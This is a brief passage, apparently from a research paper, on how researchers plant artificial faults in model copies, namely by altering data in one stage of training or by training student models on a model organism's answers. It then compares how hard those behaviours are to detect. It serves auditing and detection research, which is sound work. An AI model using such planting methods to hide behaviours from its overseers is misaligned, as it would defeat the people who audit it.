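Planting artifacts in copies of the real system is the most expensive step. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded network can probably afford to repeat the training several times with different artifacts, but the developer of a large language model can't easily repeat all of its training. Szablewski and colleagues approximated natural learning by changing part of the data in one stage of a model's original training, which required access to that data. Training student models on a model organism's answers is cheaper and produced behaviours that were at least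 as hard to find. However, nobody has shown that natural faults are hard to find for the same reasons.
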